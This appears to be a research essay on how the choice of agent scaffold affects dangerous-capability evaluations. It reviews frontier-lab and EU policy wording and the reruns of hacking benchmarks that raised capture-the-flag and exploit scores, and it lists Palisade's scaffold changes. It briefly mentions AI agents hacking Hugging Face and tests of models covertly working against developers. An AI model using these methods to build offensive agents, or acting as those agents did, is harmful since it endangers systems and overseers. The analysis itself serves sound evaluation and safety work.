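In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said the company "will evolve" the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. The announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention changing the rules on scaffolds. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

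OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company now believes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this. If the framework allows inability arguments, it will need a reference standard for models that are still in training. Nobody outside the company can have built a scaffold for such a model, so the public standard would have to rely on agents made for its predecessors.

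When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" but leaves out the older one's sentence about adversaries and the best available scaffolds.

The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. More attackers could cause the smaller harms, so applying the Frontier Governance Framework probably requires considering more of them, even though it describes them in less detail.

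For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand. A reference standard is hardly needed there, because the company isn't relying on the model's failure on a test to show that it is safe.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code is the clearest of these texts on what an evaluator has to match. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. The means it lists include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing during the test.

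Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk, and match how people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. To work out the expected use, a signatory looks at the products it plans or is considering for the model. It also looks at products that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

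Since both requirements apply, the evaluator has to meet whichever is harder. For example, a company that plans to release its model inside a coding agent can't test it in a weaker scaffold just because the attacker in its threat model is a beginner. The requirement on expected use still applies. If the company knows that customers already run its older models in OpenHands, OpenHands is relevant too. But if a skilled criminal group could build a better scaffold than either, the evaluator has to match that scaffold.

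The condition about knowledge is a weakness, because a company that doesn't look for outside scaffolds will know about fewer of them and so have fewer to match. The requirement on misuse actors reduces this problem, since an attacker can use a scaffold whether or not the developer has heard of it.

The code also deals with the upper-bound problem more directly than OpenAI does. Signatories must set safety margins that allow for both under-elicitation and improvements in capability after the assessment. For example, a model might score 12% against a danger threshold of 20%. The company might estimate that a better scaffold would add 6 points today and that new scaffolds would add another 5 over the next six months. The model would pass if the company counted only the first gain (18%) and fail if it counted both (23%). The code doesn't say how to estimate either gain.

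### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is less demanding. The company aims to give the model suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that its tests are more likely to cover the systems people will probably build with the model. This goes beyond testing the model in a bare loop, but those systems may be weaker than what the strongest plausible attacker could build.

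An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, used in 2025 and since replaced, was closer to the attacker standard. Its test was whether researchers with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers could get useful results from the model. Anthropic was to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to test versions without safety training. It was also to forecast informally how much scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. Such forecasts allowed somewhat for scaffolds that didn't exist yet, but were hard for outsiders to check because they were informal.

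### What the texts leave open

None of these policies names a benchmark or procedure for deciding which scaffold is best. That gives companies wide discretion, since two leaderboards listed scores 26 points apart for GPT-5.5 in Codex on the same version of Terminal-Bench. A company could pick the scaffold with the best average on programming tasks, use it for a hacking test where another might do better, and still reasonably claim to have used the best available scaffold.

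"Presently-available" presumably refers to the day of the test, which is a problem because customers may use the model for many months afterwards. For its most capable models covered by EU law, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its safety report. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

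OpenAI will also update a report if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training, new integrations into its own systems and serious incidents. They don't include a new scaffold built by someone outside OpenAI, although the general wording could cover it. OpenAI also says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. These could usefully include the appearance of a public agent that raises the model's score on a dangerous task above a stated number. Outsiders could then tell when OpenAI should reconsider.

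The time and compute an evaluation should use are even less clear. The Preparedness Framework calls for the highest-capability settings, which may determine how hard the model reasons, but it doesn't specify how many attempts the agent gets, how many tokens it can use or how long engineers work on the scaffold. An evaluator could choose an excellent scaffold, set the model to its highest level and still stop each run too early for any model to finish AISI's simulated corporate network. The aim of matching the threat model's adversary should rule this out, but only if the evaluator has written down what resources that adversary can use.

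### Who checks

OpenAI largely decides whether anyone else will examine its capability tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, it works with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if such evaluation is "available and feasible". The Frontier Governance Framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasons for its release decisions, but it can summarise or redact these, and the promise doesn't specifically cover the scaffold or the budget.

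The EU code goes further and normally requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test the model as well. Signatories can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched and couldn't find a suitable evaluator.

OpenAI has recently given outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get unreleased model versions, source code and evaluation data, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

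That would be enough to find out whether OpenAI's test scaffold was as good as its internal agents, but none of the assignments ITPro describes includes this comparison. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce comes closest, since it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. But those evaluations test alignment, and a model that does well on all of them could still be dangerous if a criminal used it with a better scaffold.

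### Which texts are binding

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's framework began as voluntary commitments, and each company can rewrite its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on managing misuse risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes reports on evaluation practice. Developers are not required to follow either.

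Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, and other companies have to show it some other way. Appendix 3.2 therefore has indirect legal force, and a regulator could ask a signatory which misuse actors it had in mind and how it matched them.

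California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. The law doesn't set a scaffold standard, so what a company has to do depends mostly on what it wrote in its framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its document under this law, but its promise to use the best available scaffolds is in a separate document.

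OpenAI's most demanding sentence about scaffolds is probably harder to enforce than its vaguer promise of state-of-the-art evaluations. The Frontier Governance Framework says that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which weighs against treating the sentence as enforceable. A lawyer might still argue that it is, because the same passage says that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices.

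General laws against misleading the public may also apply to voluntary promises. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices.

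OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations, which concern containment and monitoring and so don't directly affect elicitation. But if the claim about deceptive promises succeeds, a company that says it tests with the best available scaffolds may need evidence that it does.

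## Reruns of hacking benchmarks that overturned earlier scores

Rerunning a test with a better scaffold shows how much the first run missed. The best-known examples come from hacking. On InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, the published scores were 40% in 2023, 29% in March 2024, 72% in September 2024 and 95% in December 2024. The four scores come from different models, numbers of attempts and sets of tasks, so these scores alone don't show that the early evaluators missed most of what their models could do.

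### The InterCode-CTF sequence

In *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built the benchmark from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students. Two of them collected the 100 tasks in six hours. GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks with a short prompt, a command line and ten turns per task. Every success came within the first four turns. When an early approach failed, GPT-4 tended to repeat its commands with small changes.

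Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents "are not able to perform multi-step cybersecurity tasks out-of-the-box". They called this finding preliminary and suggested that extra tools might help. They also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but couldn't get them to consistently write commands in a format the scaffold could read. An evaluator who scored those runs would have recorded a spurious failure on every task.

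The scaffold came from the same group's *InterCode* (2023), which calls it "Try Again". It returns each command's output to the model until the model succeeds or runs out of turns. The group had compared it with ReAct on ordinary programming tasks, using GPT-3.5. ReAct did better on database queries (58.7% against 47.3%) but much worse on shell commands (20.5% against 46.5%). The comparison gave Try Again an advantage, because it stopped early only when the answer was right, whereas a ReAct agent decided for itself when it had finished. Still, the results gave anyone choosing a scaffold for shell-based hacking tasks in 2023 some reason to avoid ReAct, which later worked very well on such tasks.

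In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks. That count appears in Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues' *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the Palisade Research paper behind the 95% score. Google's earlier report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), similarly said that the Ultra model could solve various entry-level CTF challenges with a command line, but that all the models struggled with longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes DeepMind's result as a finding of minimal risk.

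EnIGMA then solved 72 of the 100 tasks with new interactive tools. Less than three months later, Palisade solved 81 of 85 without such tools.

### What Palisade changed

The old scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and their results, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. Turtayev and colleagues read the logs of failed runs and improved the agent over several weeks:

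1. They gave the model its full history and raised the limit on each result to 3,500 characters.
2. They raised the turn limit from 10 to 12, because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.
3. They switched on structured output, a GPT-4o feature that keeps replies in a fixed format, so the agent wrote valid commands and submitted flags correctly more often.
4. They installed the programs that the model had tried to use, moved to Kali Linux (a version of Linux for security work) and added a tool for common cryptography exercises.
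5. They adopted the ReAct loop, with GPT-4o writing both the thoughts and the actions.
6. They added a planning step before turn 12, in which o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote a plan. They also raised the turn limit to 30.
7. They allowed five attempts at each task and reset the agent and its machine between attempts.

The early changes mostly fixed failures that didn't show a lack of hacking ability, such as an agent finding the flag but having no turn left to submit it. Agents were allowed several attempts for a similar reason. DeepMind had noticed that agents often knew the right action but didn't rank it first.

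Turtayev and colleagues also tried a more elaborate design, Tree of Thoughts, hoping to solve the last few tasks. At each step it proposes five actions, tries them all and continues from the two most promising. It did no better than ReAct with a plan.

To find out which parts mattered, the team ran an ablation, changing one part of the final design at a time.

| Change to the final design | Tasks solved out of 85 | Tasks lost |
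|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Time limit of 10 seconds per command instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No extra packages installed | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Using the weaker model reduced performance the most, followed by removing structured output. The table gives only one result for each design, so chance could explain the losses of two to four tasks.

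Allowing five attempts also makes each part look less important than it would be to an attacker with only one attempt. If removing a part cut the chance of solving a task from 60% to 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would fall only from 99% to 83%.

### How much of the gain came from the scaffold

The headline scores use different denominators. This table also shows what each score would be if every excluded task counted as a failure.

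| Agent | Solved | Tasks counted | Headline score | Score out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode's original agent, with GPT-4 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| DeepMind's agent, with Gemini 1.0 | 24 | 81 | 29% | 24% |
| EnIGMA | 72 | 100 | 72% | 72% |
| Palisade's final agent, with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 81 | 85 | 95% | 81% |

Palisade left out 15 tasks, of which twelve relied on unavailable internet resources, one relied on a website that had changed, and two required the agent to look at images. It's fair to drop tasks nobody can solve any more. Dropping the image tasks is more debatable, since an attacker could use an agent that reads images. DeepMind's exclusions are also a little unclear, because Turtayev and colleagues list them as the same 15 tasks plus seven more, which would leave 78 tasks instead of 81. The difference changes Gemini's score by only about one point.

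Counting all 100 tasks cuts Palisade's lead over EnIGMA from 23 points to 9. When Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4 in the old scaffold, it solved 40 tasks in one attempt, which is 47% of their 85 tasks but would be 40% of all 100.

The change of model is a bigger problem. Palisade reports no result in the new scaffold for Gemini 1.0 or GPT-4, the models in the earlier inability claims, so 95% is not a corrected score for either. For GPT-4, it reports only that more attempts in the old scaffold raised the score from 40 tasks to 53.

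The fairest comparison uses GPT-4o throughout.

| Scaffold | Attempts per task | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 26 |
| Old | 10 | 43 |
| New, without a planning step | 5 | 78 |
| New, with GPT-4o writing the plan | 5 | 79 |

The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the new scaffold's gain. In the old scaffold, nine extra attempts added 17 tasks, or about five for each doubling. The new scaffold then solved 36 more tasks with half as many attempts. If each further doubling also added five tasks, the old scaffold would have needed about 1,300 attempts to solve 79, and such curves usually flatten well before that.

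In one attempt with the old scaffold, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4. An evaluator using only that scaffold would have reported that GPT-4o could solve about 31% of the tasks and was worse at hacking than GPT-4. An attacker with a few weeks to improve the agent could have gotten it to solve more than 90%.

The ablation doesn't show which parts of the scaffold produced the 36-task gain. The separate losses from its five changes to the scaffold itself (structured output, turns, time limit, packages and planning) add up to 21 tasks. The rest of the gain may come from parts that the team never removed, such as the ReAct loop and the full history, or from parts that work better together.

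In late 2024, an evaluator who matched EnIGMA, a strong public agent built for hacking tasks, could still have reported too low a score. Palisade beat EnIGMA's score with published prompting methods and ordinary software. A standard that requires evaluators to match the best public agents should probably also require some adaptation to the model and the tasks.

### Had the models seen the answers?

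Palisade's own results made the team suspicious. The tasks came from a public competition, and an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, giving it 12 turns for each. It produced nine correct flags, seven of them in only one or two turns, which the team took as a sign that those seven tasks were straightforward. The other two took longer.

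Nine flags are too few to explain the 95% score. If the final agent solved all nine of these tasks in the main test, excluding them leaves 72 of 76 solved, which is still 95%. Counting them as failures gives 72 of 85, or 85%.

But this check only detects flags that a model can produce on request. It would miss a model that remembers a task's solution from a public write-up, or one that recalls a flag only after seeing the files. In one run, the agent working on Task 16 used the web address from Task 54 and found Task 54's flag. The team found no other explanation for such cases and concluded that the training data for GPT models probably included part of the benchmark. That might also explain why GPT models did better than Gemini in the old scaffold.

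Contamination is less of a problem when comparing GPT-4o's scores between the two scaffolds, because the model had the same training data in both. It could still inflate the difference somewhat, because longer runs give a model more chances to use memorized material.

The later project *Capture the Flags* (2026) tests agents on CTF tasks whose code has been rewritten to look different but do the same thing. This would help identify agents that succeed only because they have seen the original code. The project had to drop several InterCode tasks, some because their reference solutions had problems, so even the corrected set of 85 may contain faults.

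### Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

Palisade modelled its rerun partly on an earlier one by Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime, a scaffold for finding such flaws, and tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta had released that spring.

In its test, Meta gave the model the whole source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta found that models did poorly and concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Glazunov and Brand thought the format was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again.

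Naptime lets a model work in the same way. It provides a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations and building precise inputs, and a debugger that can pause the program and inspect its state. The model can claim success through a reporting tool, and the scaffold then checks the claim automatically. Each attempt has up to 16 steps.

The headline results were a rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow tests, where the model must overwrite part of a program's memory, and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption tests, where it must make a program crash. The buffer overflow scores are for GPT-4 Turbo, but the 5% is from one attempt and the 100% is from ten or more. With a single attempt, Naptime scored 71% on those tests, which is the figure Barnett and Thiergart cite.

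The second pair of scores exaggerates the scaffold's effect more. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% must belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand also added AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors easier to detect, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 16% to 32%. They then found that many of the tests had an unintended, much easier solution. After they removed it, Naptime's best score with GPT-4 Turbo fell from 76% to 55%.

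The next table compares the two setups with equal numbers of attempts. The memory corruption rows use the corrected tests, with AddressSanitizer in both setups.

| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% | 20% | 100% |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 40% | 2% | 99% |
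| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% | 19% | 21% |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 22% | 32% | 58% |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14% | 28% | 20% | 47% |
| Memory corruption, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 19% | 32% | 39% |

On buffer overflows, the two stronger models scored far higher with Naptime, even with one attempt. This is the cleanest evidence from any of these reruns because the model, tasks and number of attempts are the same.

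On memory corruption, Naptime doubled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a single attempt but made little difference to the other three models, two of which did slightly worse with it. Those three improved mainly when given 20 attempts. Repeating Meta's prompt soon stopped helping, whereas Naptime let the models explore a different idea each time. The effect of a scaffold can therefore depend on how many attempts the attacker has. An evaluator who gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one attempt with each setup might have concluded that Naptime wasn't worth using.

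Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to use such a scaffold, because it has to combine several tools correctly in one run. But some failures occurred because neither the original prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When the researchers added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

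### Later reruns, including some that fell short

InterCode-CTF is now too easy for testing frontier models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) stopped reporting high-school CTF results for this reason. It uses college and professional tasks instead, with 16 runs of each, and reports pass@12. InterCode-CTF remains useful for weaker models. Wei and colleagues used it for their $36 attacker, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that run locally.

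Some reruns also beat the original score in ways that make the gain's size hard to interpret. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that its agent did better than InterCode's in every category. To save money, the paper ran o1-preview only on tasks that the agent had failed with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding those successes to the earlier total shows what an attacker with both models could do, but the sum isn't a score for o1-preview, which might have failed some of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved.

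Not every rerun produced a higher score. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on InterCode-CTF and three other benchmarks. They used D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner hands work to sub-agents, with default settings and a $3 limit per attempt. The median model recovered 79% of the InterCode flags, well below the 95% that Palisade had obtained with much older models.

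The lower score probably reflects the setup more than the models. Judging by the number of runs, each model had about one attempt per task, compared with Palisade's five. At least one task also required a download from a server that the agent could not reach, and Palisade had excluded tasks of that kind. An evaluator can therefore repeat the original mistake even with a frontier model and a specialised scaffold.

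Milner and colleagues also checked how the agents obtained their flags. On InterCode-CTF, a median of only 64% of the flags followed a demonstrated attack. In the task with the unreachable server, DeepSeek V4 Pro never ran the program it was supposed to examine. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway, the kind of recall Palisade had worried about.

Such recall seems to be rare, however. Of the 1,056 flags that agents recovered across the four benchmarks, Milner and colleagues attribute 17 to memory or outside lookup and say that agents could read 151 without carrying out an attack. The 64% figure may also be too strict for InterCode-CTF, where some tasks only ask the agent to find text in a file. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial tasks even a human reviewer can't always tell a proper solution from a shortcut.

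A result from May 2026 is harder to attribute to the setup. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa et al., 2026) checked recent reports that agents hack almost as well as people. The researchers solved 30 web-hacking tasks from the XBOW benchmark by hand to make sure they understood them, then ran GPT-5 on the tasks in three scaffolds. The first had a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject proposed actions, and the third also added a planner. With each scaffold, GPT-5 solved 19 tasks in at least one of three runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19, in one run per task. The researchers say these scores fall well short of those in the earlier reports, which did not provide the materials needed to check them.

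The more complex scaffolds made GPT-5 more reliable. The single agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, the version with an evaluator in 50, and the version with both an evaluator and a planner in 53. The most complex scaffold would therefore have raised an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt by about nine percentage points, but it would not have helped an attacker who had three attempts.

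All four agents did poorly on the same kinds of task, such as race conditions, where an attack depends on precise timing. This is better evidence of a real limit than a failure in one scaffold would be. But the three GPT-5 scaffolds had the same two tools and 50-step limit, so their matching totals don't rule out higher scores with other tools or longer runs.

### What is left of the original claims

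The reruns removed much of the evidence for the early inability claims but didn't prove the claims false. Yang and colleagues made a claim about agents "out-of-the-box", and GPT-4 did solve only 40 tasks in their simple setup, but that result doesn't set a limit on what attackers could achieve. DeepMind's claim concerned Gemini 1.0, which Palisade didn't test. Given GPT-4o's results, a better scaffold would probably have helped Gemini too, but we can't tell by how much.

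The rerun did little to contradict Meta's conclusion about real attacks. Glazunov and Brand thought that tools like Naptime still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. The benchmark's programs are small and always contain a flaw, while much of real security research is working out where to look. Similarly, a perfect score on high-school exercises doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The reruns raised the observed score O, but neither benchmark came with an established danger threshold T. A developer could have accepted the new scores and still argued that its model was safe, though it would have needed harder tests to support the argument.

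These cases are a poor guide to how large the elicitation gap usually is. Both original tests used very simple setups, which left plenty of room for improvement. A careful evaluator would probably have a smaller gap, as METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests. Researchers also have more reason to publish a rerun that triples a score than one that leaves it unchanged.

Publishing only the best reruns can make noise look like improvement. Suppose 20 teams rerun a benchmark with new scaffolds that are no better than the old one, and random variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be about 9 points above the true score. If only the team with that result publishes, readers will see a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. Noise on this scale can't explain GPT-4o's rise from 43 tasks to 79, so the largest gaps are real,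 but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

A developer that based its safety margin on the Palisade and Naptime results might therefore restrict a model needlessly, while one that relied on the XBOW result might leave almost no margin for better scaffolds. To estimate the usual gap, researchers would have to decide which evaluations to rerun before knowing any outcomes, and publish every result.

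## Whether scaffold choice matters less as models improve

Scaffolds work partly by making up for what a model doesn't do by itself. They can remind the model of its plan, catch badly formed commands and prompt it to check its answer. A model that does all this unprompted should gain less from the help. If models keep improving in this way, a plain ReAct loop may eventually elicit as much capability from a model as any attacker could, and the three reference standards would require roughly the same thing. We call this the convergence hypothesis.

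The standards could converge even if plain scaffolds continued to perform worse than elaborate ones. This would happen if the best public agents, the developer's agents and attackers' agents became about equally good. An evaluator would still have to choose a scaffold carefully, but it would matter less which standard guided the choice.

### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace's GAIA study tested the hypothesis directly. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. One prediction was that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds would be smaller for three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) than for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model tried 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each, in all three scaffolds.

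A software fault spoiled 314 of the 6,255 planned runs, all with Anthropic's models. The table shows the Level 2 gaps both counting these runs as failures and leaving them out. The last column compares only the planner-actor-rater design and the plan-first design, which had identical tools.

| Model | Level 1 gap, spoiled runs count as failures | Level 2 gap, spoiled runs count as failures | Level 2 gap, spoiled runs left out | Level 2 gap with identical tools, spoiled runs left out |
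|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.7, the most capable of the Anthropic models, had the largest gap, at 28 points. A regression confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than most of the other models did. Starace therefore rejected the prediction.

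The rejection is less clear-cut than it sounds. The three frontier models had a smaller average gap than the other two at both levels, whether spoiled runs are counted as failures or excluded. At Level 2, the frontier models' average gap was 12 points, against 15 for the other two, with spoiled runs counted as failures, and 17 against 24 with them excluded. Five models are too few to settle whether the gap shrinks as models improve, and Haiku accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

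The ReAct agent's tools also matter, because it had to use a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. At Level 2 the ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 and 6 for the others, perhaps because browsing takes more steps than searching. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the gap for Opus almost disappears. Opus's 28-point gap therefore came either from the tools or from something that both structured designs share, such as planning in advance. This distinction matters little for a reference standard, because an attacker chooses the tools as well as the loop, but it matters a great deal for the convergence hypothesis. With identical tools, the weakest model had by far the largest gap, as the hypothesis predicts, and only Gemini fits poorly.

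The size of the 28-point gap is also uncertain. The fault spoiled 43 of the 258 Level 2 runs that Opus made in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The 28-point figure leaves those runs out, which assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. The gap could be anywhere from 14 points, if all 43 would have failed, to 31, if all would have succeeded. The fault occurred when an agent tried to fetch a web page, so it may have affected difficult questions more often, in which case 28 is too high.

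GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points in the table may be noise, since none of its differences between pairs of scaffolds was statistically significant. Each gap is the highest of three noisy scores minus the lowest, so it can never be negative and tends to be above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good.

Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control costs. A model that reasons before it acts may need less help with planning, so the study could overstate what structured scaffolds add for an attacker, who would leave reasoning on. Starace also worked alone, as an independent researcher, and used questions whose answers are public. The study is still the most careful test of the hypothesis on general-assistant tasks, and it gives evaluators no reason to assume that a strong model will do well regardless of scaffold.

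### Costs and rankings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues used a larger but less controlled set of results, covering 18 models on eight benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so the cheaper scaffold reduced costs by as much as roughly two years of progress in models would. With a gap that large, an attacker could do for $500 what would cost $50,000 with the other scaffold.

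After accounting for cost and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the remaining differences in accuracy than the model did. But the same scaffold could help some models and hurt others, as happened on GAIA when Open Deep Research replaced the leaderboard's generalist agent. A scaffold built for ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, made every model cheaper to run and more accurate.

Most of the scaffolds in these data were made for a single benchmark, and they were usually compared with the weak generalist agent, which lowered the scores of other models besides o4-mini. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), moving from SWE-agent to the generalist cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the software-repair tasks from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Scaffolds would probably have explained less with a stronger baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues say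 that their results are relative to this one. Claude Opus ran and reviewed the analysis under their guidance, and they call it a first pass. The data also cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds matter less than they used to. Gundlach and colleagues think the importance of scaffolds will persist or grow.

Rankings of models changed too. On GAIA, two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed. On CORE-Bench, models that ranked higher with CORE-Agent tended to rank lower with Claude Code. The order was fairly stable on SciCode.

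This result doesn't conflict with Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses much of the same data, though Starace cites that paper as evidence that rank order remains stable across scaffolds. The paper covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It tests whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can predict how agents rank on the whole benchmark, including agents whose scaffold played no part in choosing the subset. The predictions put about 90% of pairs in the right order. An agent here is a model together with its scaffold, so a model could fall twenty places in a bad scaffold and the method would still succeed if it predicted the fall.

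Ndzomga also found that predictions of the actual scores got much worse for unfamiliar scaffolds, with the share of variance explained falling from 90% to 65%. This result is more relevant to inability arguments because they compare a score with a danger threshold, and a correct ranking helps little if the score is wrong.

### The case for convergence

People who expect scaffold choice to matter less as models improve often cite METR's results. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper. These scaffolds did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which had far more engineering behind them. Developers' training has produced much larger gains. At the rate METR has estimated, newer models multiply the time horizon by 1.8 to 2.8 every six months, and METR hasn't reported a scaffold that outperforms its own by nearly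 that much. More scaffold work therefore seems a poor use of time for anyone who can wait for better models.

An evaluator can't wait for better models, though, because the inability argument is about the model being tested. A scaffold gain that looks trivial compared with the gain from a new generation of models can still exceed the margin of safety. METR's experience is also with software tasks and scaffolds that were already good. It is weak evidence of how much the first few weeks of work improve performance in a field where nobody has built a decent scaffold, and the InterCode-CTF reruns suggest that this improvement can be very large.

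Minimal scaffolds have also caught up on some coding tests. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, developers' published scores were only 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. The survey concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as a full framework.

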